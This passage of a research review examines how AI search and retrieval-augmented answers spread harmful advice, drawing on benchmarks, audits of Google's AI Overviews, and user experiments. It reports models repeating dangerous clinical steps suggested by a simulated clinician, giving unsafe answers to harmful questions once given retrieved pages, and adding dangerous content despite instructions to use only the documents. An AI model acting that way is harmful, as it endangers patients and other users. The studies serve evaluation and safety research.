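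As with the ice answer, neither answer relevance nor faithfulness would have flagged answers that repeated a harmful page. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) avoids this problem with two other scores, both of which require a trusted answer. One measures how often a system answers correctly when the documents are right and the model's own knowledge is wrong, and the other measures the same thing when the documents are wrong and the model's knowledge is right.

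In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used misleading documents that people had written for their own reasons. They collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 related documents from Reddit. Eight models, warned that the documents might be wrong, judged whether each claim was true or false. The table shows the accuracy of five of these models.

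| Model | No documents | One retrieved | Five retrieved | Misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

All eight models did best with no documents. Retrieving five documents instead of one raised the share of claims with at least one misleading document from 21.3% to 44.8%. Only 29.8% of the claims had a misleading document of their own, so the 21.3% and 44.8% figures probably either cover just those claims or count documents that were misleading about other claims.

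Models did not consistently make more errors when given more documents. Four of the eight scored slightly higher with five documents than with one, perhaps because some of the extra documents were useful. DeepSeek R1's score changed the most, dropping nine points.

The low scores in the last column partly result from how Zeng and colleagues labelled the documents. They had GPT-4 judge each claim using one document and labelled the document misleading if GPT-4 got the claim wrong. This selects for documents that mislead language models, and it may include claims that GPT-4 would have misjudged anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments mostly matched the labels on a sample, so the labels do not reflect only GPT-4's quirks. Zeng and colleagues also report that people handled the documents better than models did, but they tested only four people on 64 examples.

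A faithfulness metric might have caught some of these errors. The Reddit posts rarely state outright falsehoods and mislead more through framing and omission. In one case, a model treated a user's opinion as proof, an inference that a strict judge could reject.

But faithfulness scores may not change when the search results get worse. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, they were statistically indistinguishable across retrieval methods. The paper attributes this to instructing the model to use only the retrieved passages, and concludes that a good instruction can keep faithfulness high even when passage quality varies.

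### On-topic passages that lack the answer

A passage can mislead a model without containing anything false. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) scores an irrelevant passage by the probability that a model given only that passage answers instead of abstaining. UDCG uses this probability, called the distracting effect, for its negative term.

One study tested seven open models on 4,700 questions from four collections, with passages from Wikipedia. Irrelevant passages that the search step ranked higher were more distracting on average. Stronger retrieval methods returned more distracting irrelevant passages, and reranking made those in the top five positions more distracting on average. This is probably because a good ranking model ranks an irrelevant passage highly only if it closely resembles an answer, and such a passage can also mislead the model that writes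 the answer.

These averages leave out the relevant passages, so they don't show that better search makes answers worse overall. A stronger system may return fewer irrelevant passages, even if the ones it does return are more deceptive. Models trained on distracting passages also answered up to 7.5% more accurately than models trained on standard RAG data.

Faithfulness is better at catching this kind of error. One of the paper's examples pairs a question about Abraham Lincoln's birth date with a passage that gives only his son's. If a model presented the son's date as Lincoln's, the passage would not support the claim, and the faithfulness score should fall. Automated checks can still miss such errors. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared Ragas faithfulness with one person's labels of whether each of 20 responses contained an unsupported claim. The two agreed on 15.

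There is now some evidence for Dallaire's previously untested hypothesis that recent models resist distraction. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) asked three recent models 270 questions about long documents. Each model read the right document either alone or with four others on the same topic that lacked the answer. The extra documents lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 70.7% for gpt-5-mini, from 74.4% to 68.2% for grok-4.3, and from 73.3% to 72.6% for gemini-3.5-flash.

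Those losses are modest, although the study did not include older models for comparison. The test also always included the right document, and the other documents were chosen because they lacked the answer, not because they supported a wrong one. A model could do well on this test and still repeat harmful advice from a page that recommends putting ice on a burn.

Small models are much easier to distract. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model answered 19.5% of 200 questions correctly without documents and about seven percentage points fewer with them, even when the instructions allowed it to rely on its own knowledge. For models of this size or smaller, adding passages that contained the answer made about as many previously correct answers wrong as adding ordinary search results did.

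### Harmful suggestions from a clinician

Bad advice can also enter the prompt through the user. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked for possible diagnoses and next steps. They ran the models at various reasoning settings, making 21 versions in total. In one condition, the prompt included notes from a simulated clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that could hurt the patient.

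Expert clinicians rated each harmful step on a World Health Organization (WHO) scale of potential harm, from mild to death. The table shows the share of steps in each category that three of the versions repeated at least once in 20 runs.

| Model | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
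| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |

A single answer is less likely to repeat a given step than these figures suggest. Averaged over all 21 versions, models repeated 32.1% of the steps rated "death" at least once, but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs. The percentages in the "death" category are all consistent with a total of just 27 steps, so Gemini's 11.1% would be three steps.

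Models may also propose some of these steps on their own, so Lopez and colleagues compared the answers with those the same models gave before seeing the notes. The overlap with the harmful steps rose by 34.2 percentage points for GPT-4o but by no more than 0.51 for any version of Gemini 3 Pro. This is fairly strong evidence that some newer models resist bad suggestions much better than GPT-4o did.

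Expert notes helped all 21 versions, which included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though this was partly because they could copy it from the expert's list. The misleading notes lowered that rate by 5.4 points on average, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

If a faithfulness check treated the clinician's notes as source text, it would count a harmful step repeated from them as supported. The step would also be relevant, since the clinician had asked what to do next. If the check ignored the notes, it might flag the step, but it would be no more likely to flag it than a sound step from the model's own knowledge.

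Lopez and colleagues also tried keeping only the steps that a model proposed in more than half of its runs, which removed most of the harmful repetition and retained 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps. When they told three models that the clinician was inexperienced or unsure, the models regained most of the lost diagnostic accuracy and repeated the milder harmful steps much less often. But this did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Its rate for steps rated "death" was 40.7% without these descriptions of the clinician and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them.

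### Accurate answers to dangerous requests

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions in 16 categories, including malware, disinformation and adult content. For each question, a search step fetched five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect unsafe text, graded the answers. Eight of the 11 models gave unsafe answers much more often when they had the paragraphs, with Llama-3-8B's rate rising from 0.3% to 9.2%.

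Most of the retrieved sets (94.7%) contained no harmful answer, which counts against the explanation that the search step had found dangerous material. For five of the models, the table separates the sets with a harmful answer from those without one.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With safe documents | With an unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
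| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Unsafe documents had a much larger effect, but they were so rare that safe documents accounted for 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers. Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, but it refused 22.2% of harmless questions in a separate test, so it may have been bad at using documents.

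An and colleagues looked at a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with safe documents. Sometimes the model used the information for a new purpose, such as turning a document on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In other cases, it added dangerous material from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that summarising sources differs so much from the models' safety training that the training no longer applies, but they did not test this explanation.

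The safe-document result has two weaknesses. An and colleagues labelled a document unsafe only if two AI judges agreed, so some of the "safe" sets may have contained harmful answers that one judge missed. The categories also include unauthorised legal practice and tailored financial advice, where an answer may break a company's policy without endangering anyone.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled more closely which documents the models received. They used Claude to write harmful questions from Wikipedia articles that contained the answers, and tested five open models on 346 of these questions. The topics included violent crime, fraud, weapons and self-harm. Each model answered every question four times: with no documents, with the page that contained the answer, with pages on the same topic that didn't contain it, and with random harmless pages. Three AI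 judges voted on whether each answer was unsafe.

All five models gave unsafe answers most often when they had the page with the answer, even though it came from Wikipedia, and least often when they had random pages. But the lower rate with random pages was partly because the models said the pages lacked the information, not because they recognised the request as dangerous.

With on-topic pages, Qwen-2.5-7B gave clearly more unsafe answers than it did without documents, and Phi-4-14B gave slightly more. The other three models returned to roughly their original rates or below. One of these was Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that became much less safe in An and colleagues' test. The two studies used different questions, documents and judges, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Together, they suggest that safe documents can make some models less safe, but not all.

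Indira Saravanan and Fraser also scored accuracy separately from safety. For these questions, an accurate answer gives the person the harmful information.

| Model | No documents | Page with the answer | On-topic pages | Random pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
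| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |

The judges rated fewer answers as unsafe than as accurate, partly because they missed some dangerous answers, including ones that gave the information with a note that it was for educational purposes. Agreement among the three judges was only moderate to substantial.

The high figures in the second column apply only when the search step finds a page with the answer, which the experiment guaranteed. The ordinary search used by An and colleagues found such a page for only 5.3% of their questions. *RAG-Safety-Bench* also excludes medical advice, and it tests fairly small models without the filters that commercial products often add.

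A faithfulness metric might flag dangerous material that a model adds from its own training, but not dangerous material that it takes from a retrieved page. A developer who compared these five models by their accuracy when given the page with the answer would choose Ministral-3-8B, which gave out the harmful information most often.

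## Audits of AI answers on live search engines

In an audit of a live product, researchers submit questions as a user would and grade the answers. Unlike in the experiments above, the product finds its own sources, but the auditors can't see every document the product retrieved or the scores its developer gives it. Most audits so far have covered Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users by mid-2025.

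### Baby care and pregnancy questions

Hu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with featured snippets, an older Google feature that shows a passage copied from a web page. To get questions that people really ask, they started from 10.4 million distinct Bing queries and kept those that had at least three words and contained "baby", "babies", "pregnant" or "pregnancy". They then removed near-duplicates and used GPT-4o-mini to discard queries about topics such as celebrities, animals and baby carrots, which left 9,516.

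For each of the two topics, they sampled up to 100 questions of each of six types (such as "when" and "how to") from the queries phrased as questions, for a total of 1,037. They also wrote three versions of 157 yes/no questions. For example, "Can infants have juice?" became "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" A program submitted all 1,508 questions from a New York address on April 8 and 9, 2025, without logging in. AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions and snippets for 32.5%.

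Two people graded the answers by hand. They rated an answer highly relevant if it stayed on topic and addressed every part of the question. They also looked for safeguards, meaning advice to consult a health professional. A safeguard was explicit if the answer called the consultation important or necessary, and implicit if the answer only offered it as an option. The graders agreed almost perfectly on relevance. They also agreed well on safeguards, but tested this on only 30 answers.

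AI Overviews were highly relevant in 97% of cases and had a safeguard in 11%. For snippets, the figures were 89% and 7%.

A missing safeguard is not itself a harm, and many questions need none. Someone who asks how long baby acne lasts usually doesn't need advice to see a doctor. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need a safeguard. Their definition of a safeguard also leaves out other kinds of warning. One AI Overview advised pregnant women to avoid Alka-Seltzer because it contains aspirin, which can increase the risk of premature birth and birth defects. That warning protects the reader even if the answer doesn't mention a doctor.

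Safeguards were also more common where they were more likely to matter. In the set of yes/no questions with three versions, 13% to 21% of AI Overviews had an explicit safeguard, depending on the wording, compared with 0% to 9% across the six ordinary question types. So the audit doesn't show that 89% of the answers were unsafe, but a developer could not have used relevance grades to tell which answers had a safeguard, since nearly all of the answers got the top grade.

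Google showed both features for 322 questions, and the two answers were inconsistent in about a third of them. Most of the inconsistencies were numerical, and some of those were trivial. For baby acne, one answer gave a few weeks or months and the other a few days to a couple of weeks. The two answers contradicted each other outright in only 1.8% of the pairs, or about six.

In one outright contradiction, the AI Overview warned that feta could be unsafe during pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among safe dairy foods. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage, so a safe answer has to mention pasteurisation. Yet both answers are relevant to the question, and the snippet's faithfulness score would be close to 1 almost by definition, because Google copies snippets from the source page.

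Other pairs differed in what they left out. In one pair, both answers recommended that pregnant women sleep on their left side, but only the snippet mentioned a higher risk of stillbirth in other positions. Hu and colleagues did not check the answers against medical guidelines, so the rate of inconsistency doesn't show how often either feature was wrong, and two consistent answers could both be wrong.

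The audit also found 157 AI Overviews that were in the code of the results page but hidden from users. About 16% of these had low relevance, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and they often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google therefore seems to screen answers before showing them, though an outside audit can't reveal its criteria.

Hu and colleagues rated the credibility of the 144 most frequently listed websites. In both AI Overviews and snippets, nearly half of the citations to these sites went to those rated low or medium. However, the medium group included Wikipedia, non-profits and commercial health publishers, whose pages are often right. Social media and shopping sites, which they rated low, made up 17% of the sites cited in AI Overviews and 9% in snippets, but 35% in the ordinary search results. By that measure, the sources in both features were better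 than those in the ordinary results.

### The Guardian's investigation

In January 2026, the Guardian reported several AI Overviews that gave misleading health advice. One apparently told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, according to *'We work to make broad improvements'* in Tom's Guide. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could be really dangerous. Many people with the disease struggle to keep their weight up, and fat is a concentrated source of calories.

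Another AI Overview answered "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" with many numbers and little context, and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk* reports that experts called this "dangerous" and "alarming" because people with serious liver disease could wrongly conclude that they were healthy.

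Nobody outside Google has published relevance or faithfulness scores for these answers, so how they would have scored can only be inferred. If someone had asked what to eat with pancreatic cancer, the advice to avoid fat would probably have scored high on answer relevance, because it is a direct recommendation about diet. Its faithfulness score is harder to guess. If a cited page recommended a low-fat diet, perhaps for a different illness, a judge might have accepted the claim. If no page did, the score should have been lower.

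The liver answer could easily have scored high on both relevance and faithfulness. The user had asked for a range and the answer gave ranges, and if the numbers matched those on the cited pages, every claim had support. The missing context about age and sex would not lower its faithfulness score.

Google defended the overall reliability of AI Overviews. According to Observatorio Global's *Google removes some of its AI summaries*, the company argued that it relies on reputable sources, keeps improving the feature, and has its own clinicians assess disputed cases. A reputable source doesn't guarantee that the liver answer was safe, because a summary can copy accurate ranges from a hospital's page and leave out who they apply to.

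Google removed some of the summaries, but Briefly's *After AI review* reported that they could still reappear if a user worded the question differently. In February, a follow-up story carried by the Irish Examiner, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that Google had removed AI Overviews for some medical searches but not all.

The February story mainly reported that users saw a disclaimer about possible mistakes only if they clicked "Show more" and read to the end of the answer, where it appeared in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny this, but said that AI Overviews frequently mention seeking medical attention in the summary itself "when appropriate". The 11% safeguard rate on baby care and pregnancy questions cannot be used to refute that reply, because Hu and colleagues did not judge when such advice was appropriate.

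Outside medicine, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes tests in which the nonprofit Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on. Its researchers reported that Google's AI gave instructions for making deepfakes and handled questions about mental health crises badly. Google disputed the report. Usable deepfake instructions would probably count as relevant, and also as faithful if they came from the cited pages.

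### Answers graded against physicians' criteria

The Guardian's cases show that bad advice reached the public, but not how common such advice is, because journalists picked the cases for being bad. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, provide a rate for a large set of questions. In September 2026 they gave Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published.

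Each HealthBench question has its own list of criteria written by physicians. An answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. In a separate check, its grades agreed with physicians' grades slightly more than the physicians' grades agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

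AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions, so Google had not withdrawn them from health searches in general. For 2,065 of these answers, the physicians had named a specific claim to avoid because it was inaccurate or potentially harmful. One such claim was a recommendation to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. Of the 2,065 answers, 22.2% contained at least one flagged claim.

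That rate doesn't apply to health searches in general. HealthBench questions are longer and often more complex than typical searches, and the rate covers only questions for which physicians had anticipated an error. Some of the flagged claims may also be wrong without being dangerous. But the result shows the value of naming errors in advance, because 93.4% of answers passed a general check for factually incorrect information, yet 28% of those contained a flagged claim.

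The answers lost more points for omissions than for false statements. AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even under accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content. Length explains part of this, because the physicians wrote their criteria for chatbot answers, which are somewhat longer than AI Overviews.

On the 413 questions about emergency referrals, 94.9% of AI Overviews recommended care with appropriate urgency. This suggests that most answers include such advice when it matters most, which makes the earlier safeguard rate of 11% less alarming. However, the two audits covered different topics, and Google may have improved the feature in the 17 months between them. About 21 of the 413 answers still failed, which could delay care in an emergency.

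### Whether cited pages support the answers

Researchers have audited the citations of answer engines since at least 2023. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes a study from that year by Liu and colleagues as the foundational audit. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), Liu and colleagues showed that answer engines frequently cited sources that did not support the claims attached to them, and introduced measures of citation precision and recall. Citation precision is close to the citation support rate in the BioGen section.

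Three recent audits of AI Overviews reached very different figures. For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested 4,326 searches in late 2025 and again in early 2026. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected answers to trending searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. Agnoli and colleagues checked the citations in their HealthBench answers.

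| Audit | What counted as support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oumi, later round | The linked pages fully back up the answer | 44% of correct answers |
| Xu and colleagues | Any page cited in the answer supports the claim | 89% of claims, and 95% on health |
| Agnoli and colleagues | A page cited for that statement supports it | About 57% of cited statements |

Some of the gap between the last two comes from differences in the rules. A true claim with the wrong link passes under Xu and colleagues' rule if a page cited elsewhere in the answer supports it, but fails under Agnoli and colleagues' rule. The questions also differed, and more than half of the trending searches were about sport. The 95% for health comes from at most 74 answers.

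The 57% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. The software that checked the statements accepted only 47%, and Agnoli and colleagues raised the estimate after finding that the software was stricter than human coders. A further 21% of all statements made factual claims with no citation.

These differences make it hard to say how faithful AI Overviews are, but two of the audits also let us compare support with correctness. Between Oumi's two rounds, Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. A developer who tracked only support would probably have concluded that the newer model was worse. Google said the study had "serious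 holes".

Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of supported statements in an AI Overview and its score for accuracy and completeness. Across 2,973 AI Overviews, the correlation was 0.01, with a confidence interval from -0.02 to 0.05. For shorter questions, which are closer to ordinary searches, it was 0.06. Answers with no citations scored about as well as the rest (40.4% against 39.2%).

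This evidence is stronger than the BioGen results, which allowed a comparison of only 17 systems, but it covers only one product. Errors by the automated graders would make any real relationship look weaker. The paper also doesn't report whether the cited pages supported the flagged claims, so we can't tell how many potentially harmful statements a faithfulness check would have caught.

Such a check would catch some bad advice. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the AI Overview told her to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write some answers mainly from its training and then look for matching citations, which would be post-rationalisation. An outside audit can't confirm this.

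Some of the pages that answer engines cite were written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Detection software classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Those pages aren't necessarily wrong, but an answer can repeat any errors they contain and still be faithful to its sources.

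### Changing answers and unrecorded injuries

Google often rewords AI Overviews even for identical searches, as Hu and colleagues noticed when they compared results from five US cities. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* points out that earlier studies of citation accuracy did not test whether repeated runs of a query return the same sources. An audit of thousands of answers can still estimate an average well. A single saved answer is weaker evidence, and one clean result doesn't prove that Google has fixed a problem, because the next person to ask may see something safer or more dangerous.

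None of these audits measured injuries. The 22.2% from HealthBench is the share of answers with flagged content, and nobody knows how many people acted on similar answers and came to harm. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that researchers currently cannot find out, because no record of such harm exists outside the platform and users have no way to report it. If someone skipped a follow-up appointment because of the liver summary, their doctor would probably never learn the reason.

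## Experiments on what people do with the answers

Nobody keeps records of the injuries that search results and AI answers cause, so most of the evidence on how readers respond comes from experiments. Researchers show participants results or answers of known quality, then measure what the participants decide or how much they trust what they read.

### Decisions after biased search results

Earlier experiments by Ryen White had shown that biased search results can change people's answers to yes/no medical questions. *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017) built on those experiments by measuring how biased results affect decisions about whether treatments work. The researchers asked 60 university students whether each of ten treatments helps, does not help, or has inconclusive evidence. One question was "Does cinnamon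 help diabetes?" The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which synthesise the clinical evidence on a treatment. Five treatments were helpful and five were not.

The students answered two of the ten questions without any search results. For the other eight, they got a page of ten results that they could open and read, but they could not run new searches. Either eight results were correct and two incorrect, or the reverse. The researchers also varied whether the first correct result appeared first or third on the page.

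| Results shown | Rank of first correct result | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly incorrect | 3 | 23% | 41% |
| Mostly incorrect | 1 | 23% | 35% |
| None | | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly correct | 3 | 59% | 13% |
| Mostly correct | 1 | 70% | 6% |

A harmful decision here means calling a useless treatment helpful or a helpful one useless. Answering "inconclusive" was always wrong but did not count as harmful.

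The students did worse with mostly incorrect results than with no search, even though every page included two correct results. For cinnamon, half of the students were right without results, and none were right after seeing mostly incorrect ones. Students who said they knew a treatment well were right somewhat more often (34%, against 20% for the rest), but still did no better than students who saw no results.

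All the results were about the treatment in question, so assessors who graded only usefulness could have given both kinds of page similar nDCG scores, even though the share of correct decisions differed by about 42 percentage points.

The rank of the first correct result mattered less than the mix of pages, and its effect was not statistically significant. The study was small and compared only two positions, so it doesn't show that nDCG and compatibility put too much weight on the top ranks.

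Like the TREC labels, this harm measure does not account for severity. Wrongly rejecting melatonin for jet lag counts the same as wrongly rejecting benzodiazepines for alcohol withdrawal, which can be fatal.

Pogacar and colleagues concluded that an incorrect document could have a "negative gain", whereas the usual measures assign it a gain of zero. Two of them, Clarke and Smucker, later helped organise TREC's Health Misinformation track.

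### What citations do to trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust an AI answer more. The study was a randomised experiment with 4,927 US adults and a preregistered analysis plan. Participants read answers to nine questions, with the text taken from Google's AI Overviews. One group saw the text alone and another saw it with clickable references. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7.

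References raised the average rating by 0.091 points, or about 1.5% of the scale's range. The effect was statistically significant overall but not for the question about how often adults need vaccines, the only one that asked for medical guidance.

For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also made a version that replaced one reference with a broken link or an irrelevant page. This lowered trust by only 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that references increase trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated.

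The experiment supports the narrower claim that people barely react when one of an answer's references is bad. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about -0.05 to 0.01, so one bad reference could have cancelled up to half the gain. The answers' wording also stayed the same, so the experiment did not test whether references make people trust harmful advice.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, and others got random ones from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust, and one raised it about as much as five. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

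Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, about 10%. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

This doesn't prove that checking lowers trust, because people may be more likely to check answers they already doubt. The comparison of zero, one and five citations probably overstates how certain its result is, because it treated about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten.

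Neither experiment compared harmful answers supported by their sources with unsupported ones, but the results suggest how readers might respond to each. Suppose an answer engine recommends holding ice on a burn and links to a page. Readers who don't open the link can't tell whether the page supports the advice. Those who open it may reject the advice if the page is about something else, but if the page also recommends ice, checking will only reassure them.

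A faithful harmful answer could therefore do more damage than an unsupported one with a citation, even though it scores higher on faithfulness. The difference may be modest. If 10 of 100 readers check the link and all 10 reject the unsupported advice, 90 might still follow it, compared with 100 for the faithful version.

We know less about how often people check citations in ordinary use. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a Pew analysis in which US users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% without one. That comparison wasn't randomised, so part of the gap may come from the kinds of questions that trigger summaries. The number of people affected could still be large, because Aral and colleagues found that Google answered 58% of their health queries with AI in 2025.

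### Decisions when the answer is wrong

People may trust an answer more without acting differently. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) measured choices directly in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. Participants had to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length, using either a conventional search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose. The last task included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong.

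People using the GPT-3.5 tool finished faster than people using conventional search and chose about as accurately when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. A second experiment added coloured highlighting to warn users about doubtful information, which helped them spot errors and improved their decisions. These experiments took place in 2023 with a model that is now very old. They also involved facts such as cargo space, where a mistake doesn't injure anyone, so people might be more careful with medical advice.

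Li and Aral also tested highlighting, marking statements with valid references in green and statements that conflicted with other online evidence in orange. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, more than references raised it. Even the version with both colours reduced trust, so such warnings may also make people doubt sound advice.

The advice to put ice on a burn would qualify for both colours, because one page supports it and others contradict it. A system that checked only the cited page would mark the advice green.

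### Sound answers that people do not use well

The largest test of medical decisions is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues), a randomised University of Oxford study published in Nature Medicine in 2026. Its 1,298 UK participants imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. They named the conditions they might have and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

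Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever sources they would normally use at home. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
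|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models did alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Compared with them, people who used their normal sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right level of care about as often. Command R+ is the model most similar to an answer engine because it searches the web before answering, but its users did no better than users of the other models.

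Part of the problem was that people often left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. An answer can be relevant to an incomplete description and faithful to its sources, but unsafe for the person who wrote the description.

Participants also often failed to use correct suggestions. The percentages imply that in at least 47% of the conversations where a model named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer did not include one. The models contributed to this by suggesting an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants had to choose among these suggestions, and 38.7% of the conditions they chose were correct.

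The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests did not predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam-style medical questions matched to scenarios in which their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, which would be an inexpensive way to test how people use an answer. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

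Developers can still score an answer's text to check whether it contains dangerous advice or omits a warning. But they have to test answers on people to find out whether those people understand the advice, choose the right part of it and follow it.

The study took place in 2024, and newer models would probably do better on the scenarios when tested without human users. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using those models would also do better. A model that asks about missing symptoms and gives one clear recommendation might fix much of the problem.

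### Evidence that assistance improves decisions

Good information often helps people make better decisions. In the 2017 search experiment, mostly correct results raised the share of correct decisions from 43% to 65% on average and reduced harmful ones. An answer engine that refused every medical question would prevent some bad decisions but also deprive users of such benefits.

Language models can also help people with medical training. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Students with a language model identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, which involved a rare disease that inflames blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

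This result is much better than the Oxford study's, perhaps because medical students know which details matter and can judge a list of possible diagnoses. Medical training doesn't guarantee a large benefit, though. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with a language model did only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

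People may also be more sceptical of chatbots than the experiments on citations suggest. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, describes experiments in which people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. However, most of that evidence is about what people intended to do rather than what they did.

### Hypothetical patients and missing outcomes

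None of the participants in the treatment, citation and Oxford experiments faced the consequences of their decisions. The students pretended to have a question about a treatment, and the participants in the Oxford study did not have the symptoms they read about. Someone in real pain might check an answer more carefully, or might panic and follow the first instruction they see, so the experiments could overstate or understate how much people rely on the answers.

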